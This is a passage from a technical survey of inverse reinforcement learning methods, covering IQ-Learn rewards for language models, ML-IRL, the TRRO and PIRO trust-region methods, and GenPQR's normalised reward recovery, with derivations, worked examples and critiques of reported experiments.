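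To evaluate the reward, Wulfmeier and colleagues summed it over generated texts and compared the ranking with standard quality metrics. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number is assessed. For standard fine-tuning it was about zero. One reason is that adding a constant to all of a state's scores leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so likelihood training does not determine $V$ and the implied reward contains arbitrary offsets. The squared penalty determines these offsets. Consistent correlations also required mixing the model's own samples into training, so the offline version, which uses less compute, does not give the full benefit.

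Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead drop the penalty. They prove that with $\gamma=1$ and no reward regulariser, IQ-Learn on tokens is the same as supervised fine-tuning, which is the undiscounted case of the link to cloning described above. They infer that a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token, $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ up to shaping, and try to improve the model by reinforcement learning on such a reward.

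Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 100,000 demonstrations, then retrained with a reward equal to the fine-tuned model's log-probability minus that of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. With GPT-4o as judge, the retrained models won 55% to 67% of comparisons against their fine-tuned versions on three benchmarks. When the reward was the log-probability alone, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. In theory, that reward should bring no gain, because the entropy-regularised optimum for $\ln\pi$ is $\pi$ itself, and without the entropy term the reward favours short answers. The improvement therefore seems to come from pushing the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it, and gives little evidence about whether fine-tuning recovers the demonstrators' reward.

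Li and colleagues also prove that, with a strongly convex reward regulariser, the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy's occupancy. Their equivalence result omits that regulariser, so the bound does not apply there. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by training a separate token-level reward, which can also rank candidate answers when the model is in use.

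### Does the reward absorb the dynamics?

IQ-Learn's reward is a difference between values that depend on where actions led during training, whereas an explicit reward network does not take the transition function as input. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* learns an explicit reward by maximum likelihood because, it argues, this dependence makes implicit rewards inaccurate when the dynamics change. Garg and colleagues list this as a limitation of IQ-Learn.

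Garg and colleagues recover a reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, where the next state $s'$ is sampled from the environment. If someone computes this reward in a new environment and trains an agent on it, the agent would reproduce the old policy, however badly it suits the new environment, because potential shaping with $\Phi=V$ turns the reward into $\ln\pi_Q(a\mid s)$.

One remedy, which Garg and colleagues suggest as future work, is to average over the old next states and store the result as a fixed function of state and action. The middle row below shows the outcome of this remedy in the two-state example with a weak penalty, after the two actions swap destinations. The other two rows match the AIRL rewards compared earlier.

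| Reward given to the new agent | Moves to state 1 |
|---|---|
| $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, next state from the new environment | 29% |
| The same reward, averaged over old next states and stored | 46% |
| A reward that depends only on the state | 71% |

Storing the reward helps, but the action bonus $w=0.52$ still pulls the agent towards the old action.

An adversarial method with the same squared penalty and an unrestricted state-action reward would leave the same error, because rewards and $Q$-functions correspond one to one and both methods therefore have the same solution, including $w=0.52$. An explicit reward network does make it easier to restrict the reward, for example to depend only on states. Garg and colleagues adapt IQ-Learn for this purpose by replacing the expert's actions in the loss with samples from the current policy, which removes the incentive to reward particular actions.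 In a point-mass maze, the resulting reward was high on every side of the goal, as a reward for location should be. They prove that an idealised version brings the learner's state frequencies closer to the expert's in every round, once entropy is counted.

There is little direct experimental evidence on either side. Garg and colleagues found that IQ-Learn performed well with new starting states and unseen goals, but those tests did not change the transitions. The objection is weaker for language models, because appending a token works the same way after training as before. It still applies when the model converses with users or calls tools, because the next state then depends on their replies.

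## Maximum-likelihood methods and trust-region reward updates

IQ-Learn saves computation by not fitting a separate reward, but the reward it recovers depends on the dynamics of training. Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) keeps an explicit reward and reduces the computation needed to fit it. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithm. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) added a limit on how much the reward can change in one step.

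### The cost of the nested loop

ML-IRL looks for the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi J_\Omega(r_\theta,\pi),$$

where $\Omega$ is the Shannon regulariser. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

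For a linear reward, this is, up to scale, the same difference in features that appears in maximum causal entropy IRL. The second expectation takes the most computation because it requires trajectories from $\pi_\theta$, which changes whenever $\theta$ does. The obvious algorithm therefore trains a policy to convergence in an inner loop before each reward step in the outer loop. If training a simulated robot takes a million environment steps, 200 reward steps require 200 million environment steps.

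### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng and colleagues replace the inner loop with a single improvement of the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the soft action values $Q_k$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q_k(s,a)}$.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert and one from $\pi_{k+1}$.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the learner's total from the expert's, and move $\theta$ by $\alpha$ times the difference.

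The first two steps make up one round of soft policy iteration. Under a fixed reward, a round never makes the policy worse, and repeated rounds converge geometrically to $\pi_\theta$. Here the reward changes after every round, so the learner's trajectories come from a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward.

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, computing $Q_k$ exactly still requires solving a system of 1,000 linear equations, which takes about 340 million multiplications. Soft value iteration needed about 7 billion for the same problem in the earlier count.

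For robots, soft actor-critic (SAC) replaces the exact policy step. Each round continues training the previous round's networks for 10 episodes, samples five trajectories, and takes one gradient step on the reward network. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the policy trains for at most 10,000 steps between reward updates. A nested loop could use all one million steps of the Hopper run on a single reward update.

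If the reward depends only on the state, the gradient does not involve the expert's actions, so the same algorithm works on demonstrations that record only states.

### What the convergence rate covers

The step size is $\alpha=\alpha_0/K^\sigma$, where $K$ is the planned number of rounds and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues call this step size decaying, but it stays constant within a run. A longer run simply uses smaller steps throughout. Zeng and colleagues prove two bounds:

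$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\big\|\ln\pi_{k+1}-\ln\pi_{\theta_k}\big\|_\infty=O(K^{-1})+O(K^{-\sigma}),$$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\big\|^2=O(K^{-\sigma})+O(K^{\sigma-1})+O(K^{-1}).$$

The top line bounds the policy's lag. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the learner's action values, and let $L_r$ bound the gradient of the reward. Then

$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+\frac{2L_r}{1-\gamma}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|.$$

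The initial error decays geometrically, which produces the $K^{-1}$ term in the average. Each reward step adds error proportional to the size of the step, which produces the $K^{-\sigma}$ term.

The bottom line bounds the squared gradient, which is zero when the reward is at a stationary point. Smaller steps reduce the policy's lag but slow the reward's progress, and the $K^{\sigma-1}$ term measures this slowdown. Setting $\sigma=1/2$ balances the two effects and gives a rate of $K^{-1/2}$. The bound on the gradient norm therefore shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

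Chen and colleagues give $O(K^{-1})+O(K^{-\sigma})$ as the likelihood's convergence rate, but that rate applies only to the lag. The distinction matters when $\sigma$ is large. With $\sigma=0.9$, the lag shrinks almost as fast as $1/K$, while the bound on the squared gradient shrinks only as $K^{-0.1}$.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Under every policy, each state is reachable from every other, and the effect of the starting state fades geometrically. This excludes tasks with a state that the agent can never leave.
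- The gradient of the reward with respect to $\theta$ is bounded and changes smoothly. The reward networks in the experiments used ReLU units, whose gradients jump.
- The algorithm knows the exact action values of its current policy. The constants also grow with the number of states and actions, so the proof does not cover continuous control.

The constants can be large. In the worst case, the recursion above allows a lasting error of $4L_r^2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^3$ in the action values. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_r=1$, keeping that error below 0.1 requires a step size below $2.5\times10^{-8}$.

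For a neural-network reward, a stationary point need not be the best reward. With a linear reward the problem is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum. (On a finite dataset with random transitions, the sampled gradient belongs to the min-max objective, which can differ from the likelihood.)

### ML-IRL with one demonstration

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots, using one demonstration and six runs per robot. The closest competitor was f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching the expert's state frequencies. On Ant, ML-IRL with a state-action reward scored 4,984 and f-IRL scored 4,572. On the other four robots, the better version of ML-IRL led by less than 3%, which is within the spread between runs.

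The comparison with IQ-Learn is less informative. IQ-Learn was unstable in these runs, so Zeng and colleagues copied its published scores for Ant and Humanoid. In the published Ant result, IQ-Learn scored 4,363 imitating an expert that scored 4,700, whereas the expert here scored 5,926. IQ-Learn reached 93% of its expert's score, while ML-IRL reached 84% of its own.

### A surrogate that holds the old policy fixed

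Individual reward steps can make the demonstrations less likely even when the average gradient is small. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) aims to rule out such steps. Its approach is based on TRPO, GAIL's policy optimiser, which limits each policy update.

The log-likelihood equals the expert's expected discounted reward minus the regularised return of the optimal policy:

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-J_\Omega(r_\theta,\pi_\theta).$$

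Evaluating it for a new reward requires that reward's optimal policy. TRRO instead uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the optimal policy for the current reward $r_{\text{old}}$, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-J_\Omega(r_\theta,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Evaluating this surrogate for any candidate reward requires only trajectories from the expert and the old policy. At $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the surrogate equals $\ell$ because the two policies coincide. Their gradients are also equal there, because a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its regularised return.

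The surrogate overestimates the objective away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$ because it compares the expert with a policy that is no longer optimal for the new reward. The earlier two-state example, in which the expert's true weight is $\theta=1$, shows how large this overestimate can be when $\theta_{\text{old}}=0$.

| Candidate θ | Surrogate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| 0.5 | −5.98 | −6.23 |
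| 1 | −5.03 | −6.01 |
| 2 | −3.13 | −6.73 |
| 3 | −1.24 | −8.45 |

The surrogate rises without limit, but by $\theta=3$ the likelihood is well below its starting value. TRRO therefore subtracts a penalty for moving. Let $\varepsilon(\theta)$ be the largest change in reward at any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 applies to finitely many actions, $A$ in number, and rewards of size at most $R$:

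$$\ell(\theta)\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\,\varepsilon(\theta),$$

$$C=\frac{2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{(5-\gamma)AR+(2+\gamma-\gamma^2)A\ln A}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Each round of TRRO finds the exact optimal policy for the current reward and then maximises the right-hand side of this inequality over $\theta$. At $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the penalty is zero, so the right-hand side equals the current log-likelihood, and its maximum is at least that high. The new log-likelihood is at least as high as that maximum, so the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. Procedures of this kind are called minorisation-maximisation.

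### The theorem's constant allows no step

With this value of $C$, the likelihood never falls because the reward never changes. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the discounted totals of the expert and the old policy each change by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the surrogate can rise by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is more than $2A\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is always larger, so the old reward maximises the bound.

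For CartPole, Chen and colleagues calculate $C$ with two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$. The surrogate can then increase by at most $20\varepsilon$, while the penalty is about $111{,}374\,\varepsilon$. In a footnote, they suggest a wider search if the bound has a local maximum at the old reward, but that would not help here because the maximum is global.

A quadratic penalty would repair the argument. The surrogate exceeds the log-likelihood by exactly the discounted KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, over the states that the old policy visits. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the optimal action values by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the KL divergence in each state to half the square of that number. The total excess is then at most

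$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For small changes, this is less than the surrogate's gain, so some step improves the likelihood whenever the gradient is nonzero. But the guaranteed steps are tiny. In the two-state example, the bound is highest at $\theta=0.0019$.

### Is it the first stability guarantee?

Chen and colleagues say TRRO provides the first formal guarantee of stability in IRL. Zeng and colleagues' theorem is older, but it applies only to an average over rounds, so individual steps can lower the likelihood. They also list earlier convergence analyses, including two of adversarial imitation with a regularised reward. Convergence results of this kind do not imply improvement at every step.

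Before TRRO, Zeng and colleagues had already proved that the gradient of the likelihood is Lipschitz, with a constant $L_c$. By a standard result in optimisation, an exact gradient step with a step size below $2/L_c$ therefore never lowers the likelihood. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' argument that gradient steps cannot rigorously ensure improvement at every step. In the two-state example, any step size below 0.98 is safe. A step size of 0.49 takes $\theta$ from 0 to 0.93 in one round and raises the log-likelihood from −6.93 to −6.02.

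TRRO's guarantee requires the exact optimal policy, as does an exact gradient, so the theory brings back the nested loop that ML-IRL removed. In 2026, Diwan and colleagues noted that classical IRL, which solves the reinforcement-learning problem before each gradient step, already guarantees monotonic improvement. TRRO adds an explicit bound in terms of the change in reward, although that bound permits no change.

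Diwan and colleagues' own method, described with the mirror descent methods, gives monotonic improvement without a full reinforcement-learning run in every round.

### From TRRO to a practical algorithm

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) is the version of TRRO that Chen and colleagues used in experiments. It departs from the theory in several ways:

- SAC trains the policy for a limited time, so the policy is only approximately optimal for the current reward.
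- An adjustable coefficient $\mu$ replaces $C$.
- The square root of the summed squared reward changes, over sampled expert and learner pairs, replaces the largest change over all pairs. The reward can therefore change a great deal at pairs outside the sample.
- Gradient steps replace the full maximisation over $\theta$.
- Actions may be continuous, although $C$ grows without limit as the number of actions increases.

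After each round, PIRO compares how far the reward moved with a target distance, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the reward moved more than 1.5 times the target, $\mu$ grows by a factor of 1.5, and if it moved less than the target divided by 1.5, $\mu$ shrinks by the same factor. The new $\mu$ applies only to the next round. PIRO never undoes a step that went too far, so it doesn't guarantee improvement at every step.

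Chen and colleagues obtained a final score of 19.1 on CartPole with the theoretical $C$ and 313.6 with an adaptive coefficient between 0.001 and 10.

The listed settings for the main experiments use one reward gradient step per round. That step starts from the old reward, where the distance is zero and its gradient is undefined, so the code has to treat the gradient as zero. The penalty then has no effect, and PIRO reduces to ML-IRL with different implementation choices, such as a larger reward network. Unless the code ran more steps than listed, the experiments did not test the trust region.

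In the sensitivity tests, varying the target between 0.1 and 1, or the two scaling factors between 1 and 2, made little difference to the scores. Chen and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but an inactive penalty would produce the same result.

### PIRO on robots, mazes and a robotic hand

The main experiments covered five MuJoCo robots and four Gym-Robotics tasks, three in which an ant navigates a maze and one in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. Each method had one demonstration per task, except for the pen task, where it had ten. The baselines were behavioural cloning and eleven imitation or IRL methods, including GAIL, AIRL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL and ML-IRL. The scores are averages over five runs.

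| Task | Expert | ML-IRL | Best other baseline | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 3,590 (IQ-Learn) | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 1,848 (IQ-Learn) | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 4,158 (GAIL) | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,536 (GAIL) | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 9,645 (DAC) | 12,587 |
| Ant maze, small | 35.6 | 4.2 | 11.9 (HyPE) | 25.7 |
| Ant maze, medium | 26.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 (IQ-Learn, MM) | 9.4 |
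| Ant maze, large | 11.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 (AIRL) | 8.8 |
| Pen | 1,063 | −251 | 44 (cloning) | 254 |

(DAC, HyPE and MM are adversarial imitation methods.)

PIRO had the highest score on every task except Hopper, but some baselines did much worse than in earlier work. With one demonstration, f-IRL scored 4,572 on Ant and 5,244 on Humanoid in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but only 980 and 470 here. IQ-Learn's published score on Humanoid was 5,227, compared with 1,848 here. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings except for batch sizes and training steps, which they standardised, and this may have hurt some methods.

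ML-IRL is the more reliable comparison because it scored higher here than in its own paper on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. PIRO beat it by 1% to 18% on the MuJoCo robots, but the published scores do not include the spread between runs. PIRO's leads on the mazes and the pen task are much larger, and the listed settings do not explain them. PIRO's rounds took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as ML-IRL's, which took 93 to 166 seconds.

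Stability is the paper's main claim, but in these experiments Chen and colleagues assess it only by looking at learning curves. They report no numerical measure of it, such as how often the score or the likelihood fell. PIRO's curves look steadier than most, but they fluctuate in the mazes.

### How PIRO's reward recovery was tested

The scores in the table are returns under the true reward, so they measure policy imitation and not reward recovery, although the heading they appear under names both. Chen and colleagues tested reward recovery directly on a 7×7 grid, where the true reward was minus the distance to a target square. They plot the recovered and true rewards side by side and call them highly consistent, but give no correlation or error. The learner's total reward was −8.48, slightly better than the expert's −9.24.

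In another test, they learned a reward in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and then added random wind. Policies based on that reward usually landed. The evidence is pictures of individual landings, without average scores or a comparison with other methods.

The animal study used twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo, annotated with each animal's position and behaviour. The model's 25 discrete actions were 15 behaviours and 10 moves between zones of the enclosure. The state recorded the animal's zone and how many other meerkats were near or far. Chen and colleagues cut the data into demonstrations of 30 transitions and assumed that all the meerkats followed the same policy.

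PIRO had the lowest weighted mean error in reproducing how often the meerkats visited each zone, ahead of AIRL and IQ-Learn. This error measures how well the final policy fits the data, although Chen and colleagues present it as a sign of stable learning. The meerkats' true reward is unknown, and many rewards could produce the same visiting frequencies, so the study cannot show whether PIRO recovered the right one.

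## Estimating the policy first and solving for the reward afterwards

Most of the methods so far learn a reward and a policy in the same training run. Under Shannon regularisation, an analyst can instead estimate the expert's policy by supervised learning and then calculate a reward from that estimate, using a formula that gives all the rewards consistent with a given policy.

### All the rewards that fit a policy

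Take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that it is optimal at temperature $\lambda$ for exactly the rewards

$$r_f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state.

To prove it, guess that $f$ is the soft value function for $r_f$. The action values are then $Q(s,a)=r_f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]=f(s)+\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. Their soft value is

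$$\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}=f(s)+\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=f(s),$$

so the guess satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. The softmax of $Q/\lambda$ is $\pi$, as required. Conversely, if $\pi$ is optimal for some reward $r$ with value function $V$, the softmax formula gives $Q-V=\lambda\ln\pi$. Substituting $Q=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ puts $r$ in the form above with $f=V$.

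The free function is therefore the expert's value function, about which the policy gives no information. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a reward consists of 10,000 numbers. Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, the policy fixes only 9,000 of them and leaves one free number per state.

The same ambiguity arises with continuous actions. Cao and colleagues analyse a system with one state variable, one action, linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, for which the optimal policy is Gaussian. The reward has six coefficients and the policy has three (a slope, an offset and a width). A quadratic $f$ accounts for the other three, so the policy does not determine the reward even when the reward is known to be quadratic.

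Cao and colleagues show that the policy at successive steps identifies the reward up to a constant if the task has a fixed number of steps, the final payoff is known, the reward does not change over time, and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the earlier two-state example, the agent earns $\theta$ in state 1 and a bonus $w$ for choosing to move there. With no final payoff, it chooses that move with probability $\sigma(w)$ at the last step, when only the bonus matters, and $\sigma(0.9\,\theta+w)$ one step earlier. These two probabilities determine both weights. If the number of steps is not fixed, the analyst needs an added rule for choosing $f$, or demonstrations from several experts who share a reward but face different dynamics.

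### What behavioural cloning already gives

Setting $f=0$ gives the reward $\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, which behavioural cloning already estimates. This reward is enough for comparing policies as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every compatible reward then gives the same difference in value between any two policies, because the rewards differ only by potential shaping, which shifts every policy's value in a given state by the same amount.

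In the two-state example with $\theta=1$ and $w=0$, starting from state 0, always moving to state 1 is worth 9 under the true reward and always moving to state 0 is worth 0. With $\ln\pi$ as the reward, the two policies are worth −3.41 and −12.41, so the difference is still 9. A hospital that wants to rank treatment policies by its doctors' implied preferences could therefore stop after fitting a classifier, if it accepts that the doctors act as regularised optimisers.

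The result does not cover using the reward under different transitions or a different discount factor, or interpreting individual rewards. These uses require choosing $f$.

### Fixing an average reward in each state

GenPQR, the method that the same paper introduces, makes this choice through a normalisation. The name stands for "generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward". The analyst specifies a reference distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$ over actions and a number $g(s)$ for each state, and requires

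$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

When $g=0$, the reward for doing nothing is zero if $\mu$ puts all its weight on that action, and the rewards in each state average to zero across actions if $\mu$ is uniform. In medicine, $\mu$ could be standard care and $g$ its average outcome in historical records.

Inserting $r_f$ into this condition, with $\lambda=1$, gives

$$f(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

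This is the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that follows $\mu$ and collects $g-\ln\pi$. It contains no maximum and no log-sum-exp, so it is linear, and it has exactly one solution. GenPQR solves the equivalent equation for action values with the opposite sign,

$$Q(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

and the reward follows in closed form:

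$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)+g(s).$$

With logged states, actions and next states, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as the estimate of $\ln\pi$.
2. Start from $Q=0$. For each logged transition, calculate the right-hand side of the equation for $Q$ at the observed next state, then fit a new $Q$ to these targets by regression. Repeat, and put the final $Q$ into the formula for the reward.

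The repeated regression is fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for evaluating a policy from logged data. GenPQR needs no simulator, and the analyst can change the normalisation without refitting the policy.

The two-state expert moves to state 1 with probability 0.711 from either state. Four choices of $f$ give the following rewards.

| Rule | State 0, move to 0 | State 0, move to 1 | State 1, move to 0 | State 1, move to 1 |
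|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=0$, the cloned log-policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| Rewards average zero in each state | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Moving to state 0 earns nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rewards average 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rewards produce the expert's behaviour, but only the last is the true reward. GenPQR finds it because $g$ contains the true average for each state. The rewards from the other rules explain the same choices as a preference for one of the actions.

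### Anchor actions and discrete-choice models

Economists have long used normalisations of this kind, often by giving a known payoff to inaction or to an outside option. Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, for example, sets the payoff of one option to zero. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that, with Gumbel shocks, differences in value between actions can be recovered from the log-odds of observed choices. The result on policy comparison extends the same idea.

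Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, brought this approach to IRL with neural networks. Their method assumes one anchor action $a_0$ with a known reward $g(s)$ in every state. Since $V(s)=Q(s,a_0)-\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)$, the anchor's own action value satisfies

$$Q(s,a_0)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a_0)-\ln\pi(a_0\mid s')\mid s,a_0\big].$$

DeepPQR fits this equation by regression to get the value of the anchor action, then adds $\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)$ to get the value of every other action. A second regression, on next states, extracts the reward. The method allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action, which AIRL's recovery theorem does not. But the first regression can use only transitions on which the expert took the anchor action. GenPQR learns from all the transitions and does not need the second regression.

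Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, with staying out as the anchor. For American Airlines, the five most rewarding markets all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which fits what economists know about hubs and costs. The recovered reward also predicted entry decisions better than a linear discrete-choice method. When Geng and colleagues simulated more non-stop competitors, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. They attribute this to confounders missing from the data. A market that is attractive for unrecorded reasons draws both American and its rivals, so the method attributes some of the market's appeal to the rivals' presence.

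DeepPQR was also tested with incorrect assumptions. When the true reward depended only on the state and the anchor was picked at random, AIRL recovered the reward better than DeepPQR did. An incorrect temperature also caused large errors. If the anchor earns zero, the recovered reward is proportional to the assumed temperature $\lambda$, so assuming 1 when the true value is 0.1 makes every reward ten times too large.

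### GenPQR's error bound

GenPQR's finite-sample theorem bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward over the expert's own state-action pairs. If both estimation steps converge at standard rates, then up to constants and logarithms

$$\|\hat r-r\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}\,C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{p_{\min}\,n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of transitions, $d_Q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the complexity of the regression and classifier models, and $\varepsilon$ is the regression model's worst error in representing the Bellman targets. Every action probability, true or estimated, is at least $p_{\min}$. $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a\mid s)$ to $\pi(a\mid s)$, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is that ratio multiplied by two factors that measure how well the data cover the states that $\mu$ would visit.

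The bound therefore depends strongly on the choice of $\mu$. If the expert takes the anchor action 1% of the time, $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is 100. This constant appears twice under the root, so the bound grows by a factor of at least 100. If $\mu$ is the expert's own policy, $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is 1.

DeepPQR's earlier theorem required a bound on the largest error in $\ln\pi$ over all state-action pairs and covered only one neural-network design. GenPQR's theorem requires a bound only on an average error (the KL divergence from the expert's policy to the estimate) and allows any regression model.

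### Experiments with up to 40 actions

The experiments use a synthetic environment adapted from DeepPQR's, with five continuous state variables, five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and an anchor action whose true reward is zero. Both methods use the same policy estimate from AIRL. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward over 100 runs (lower is better).

| Trajectories of 10 steps | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
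|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when anchor actions are scarce, as expected from the difference between their regressions. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, the anchor appeared only about 800 times, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Cloning the policy with a simple classifier also worked better than taking it from AIRL. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's error was 0.37 with the cloned policy and 0.63 with AIRL's, and the cloned version ran more than five times faster. AIRL's own state-only reward had an error of 2.17 and no correlation with the true reward, which it could not have represented because the true reward depended on the action. Using $\ln\pi$ directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

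A further experiment used 20 actions and two datasets generated by the same expert policy. One contained 2,500 trajectories of states and actions without rewards, and the other contained states and noisy rewards without actions. Averaging the rewards by state in the second dataset estimates $g$ for $\mu=\pi$, so the two datasets determine the normalisation only when combined.

| Method | Trajectories with rewards | Mean squared error |
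|---|---|---|
| DeepPQR, anchor | none | 2.253 |
| GenPQR, anchor | none | 0.443 |
| GenPQR, two datasets | 100 | 0.452 |
| GenPQR, two datasets | 1,000 | 0.234 |
| GenPQR, two datasets | 5,000 | 0.210 |
| GenPQR, true $\pi$ and $g$ | not needed | 0.097 |

The improvement comes from observing rewards, which is not possible in most IRL problems. The last row shows that errors in the fitted $Q$ account for a substantial part of the remaining error. The normalisation was true by construction in every experiment, so the results measure how well GenPQR estimates a reward when the normalisation is correct.

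### Continuous actions: a proof and an algorithm, but no test

For continuous actions, an appendix to the GenPQR paper replaces sums with integrals and proves that the normalised reward is still unique. Its algorithm estimates a conditional density instead of training a classifier, and approximates the integrals by sampling actions from $\mu$. The appendix gives no error bound or experiments for this version.

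Its assumptions also exclude some common cases. The log-density must be bounded, but that of a Gaussian policy over unbounded torques falls without limit away from the mean. The reference distribution $\mu$ must also have a density. With torques in a box, this rules out a single anchor such as zero torque, because one exact value has probability zero. An analyst would have to fix the average reward over a range of small torques instead. Estimating a density over seven torques is also much harder than classifying five actions, and the rest of the method depends on the logarithm of that density.

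### The least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues choose $f$ without asking the analyst for $\mu$ or $g$. They take the compatible reward with the smallest mean square under $\rho$, the long-run distribution of the expert's states and actions:

$$f_{\text{LS}}=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r_f(s,a)^2\big].$$

The root mean square of $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ is at least $1-\gamma$ times that of $f$, so changing $f$ always changes $r_f$, and the solution is therefore unique. Geometrically, the rule removes from $\lambda\ln\pi$ every component that a choice of $f$ could produce.

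In the two-state example, the rule selects $\theta=0.45$ and $w=0.50$, plus a constant that makes the average reward zero. IQ-Learn's squared penalty gave slightly different values, 0.42 and 0.52, because IQ-Learn weights states by discounted frequency. The rule does not select the true reward because its mean square is 0.205 after the same centring, compared with 0.092 for the selected reward.

More generally, the expert's average reward in each state at the minimum must equal $\gamma$ times its average reward on the step before arriving there. Few real rewards would satisfy this condition, and nothing about a driver's preferences, for example, would make them do so.

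### Guarantees from one long demonstration

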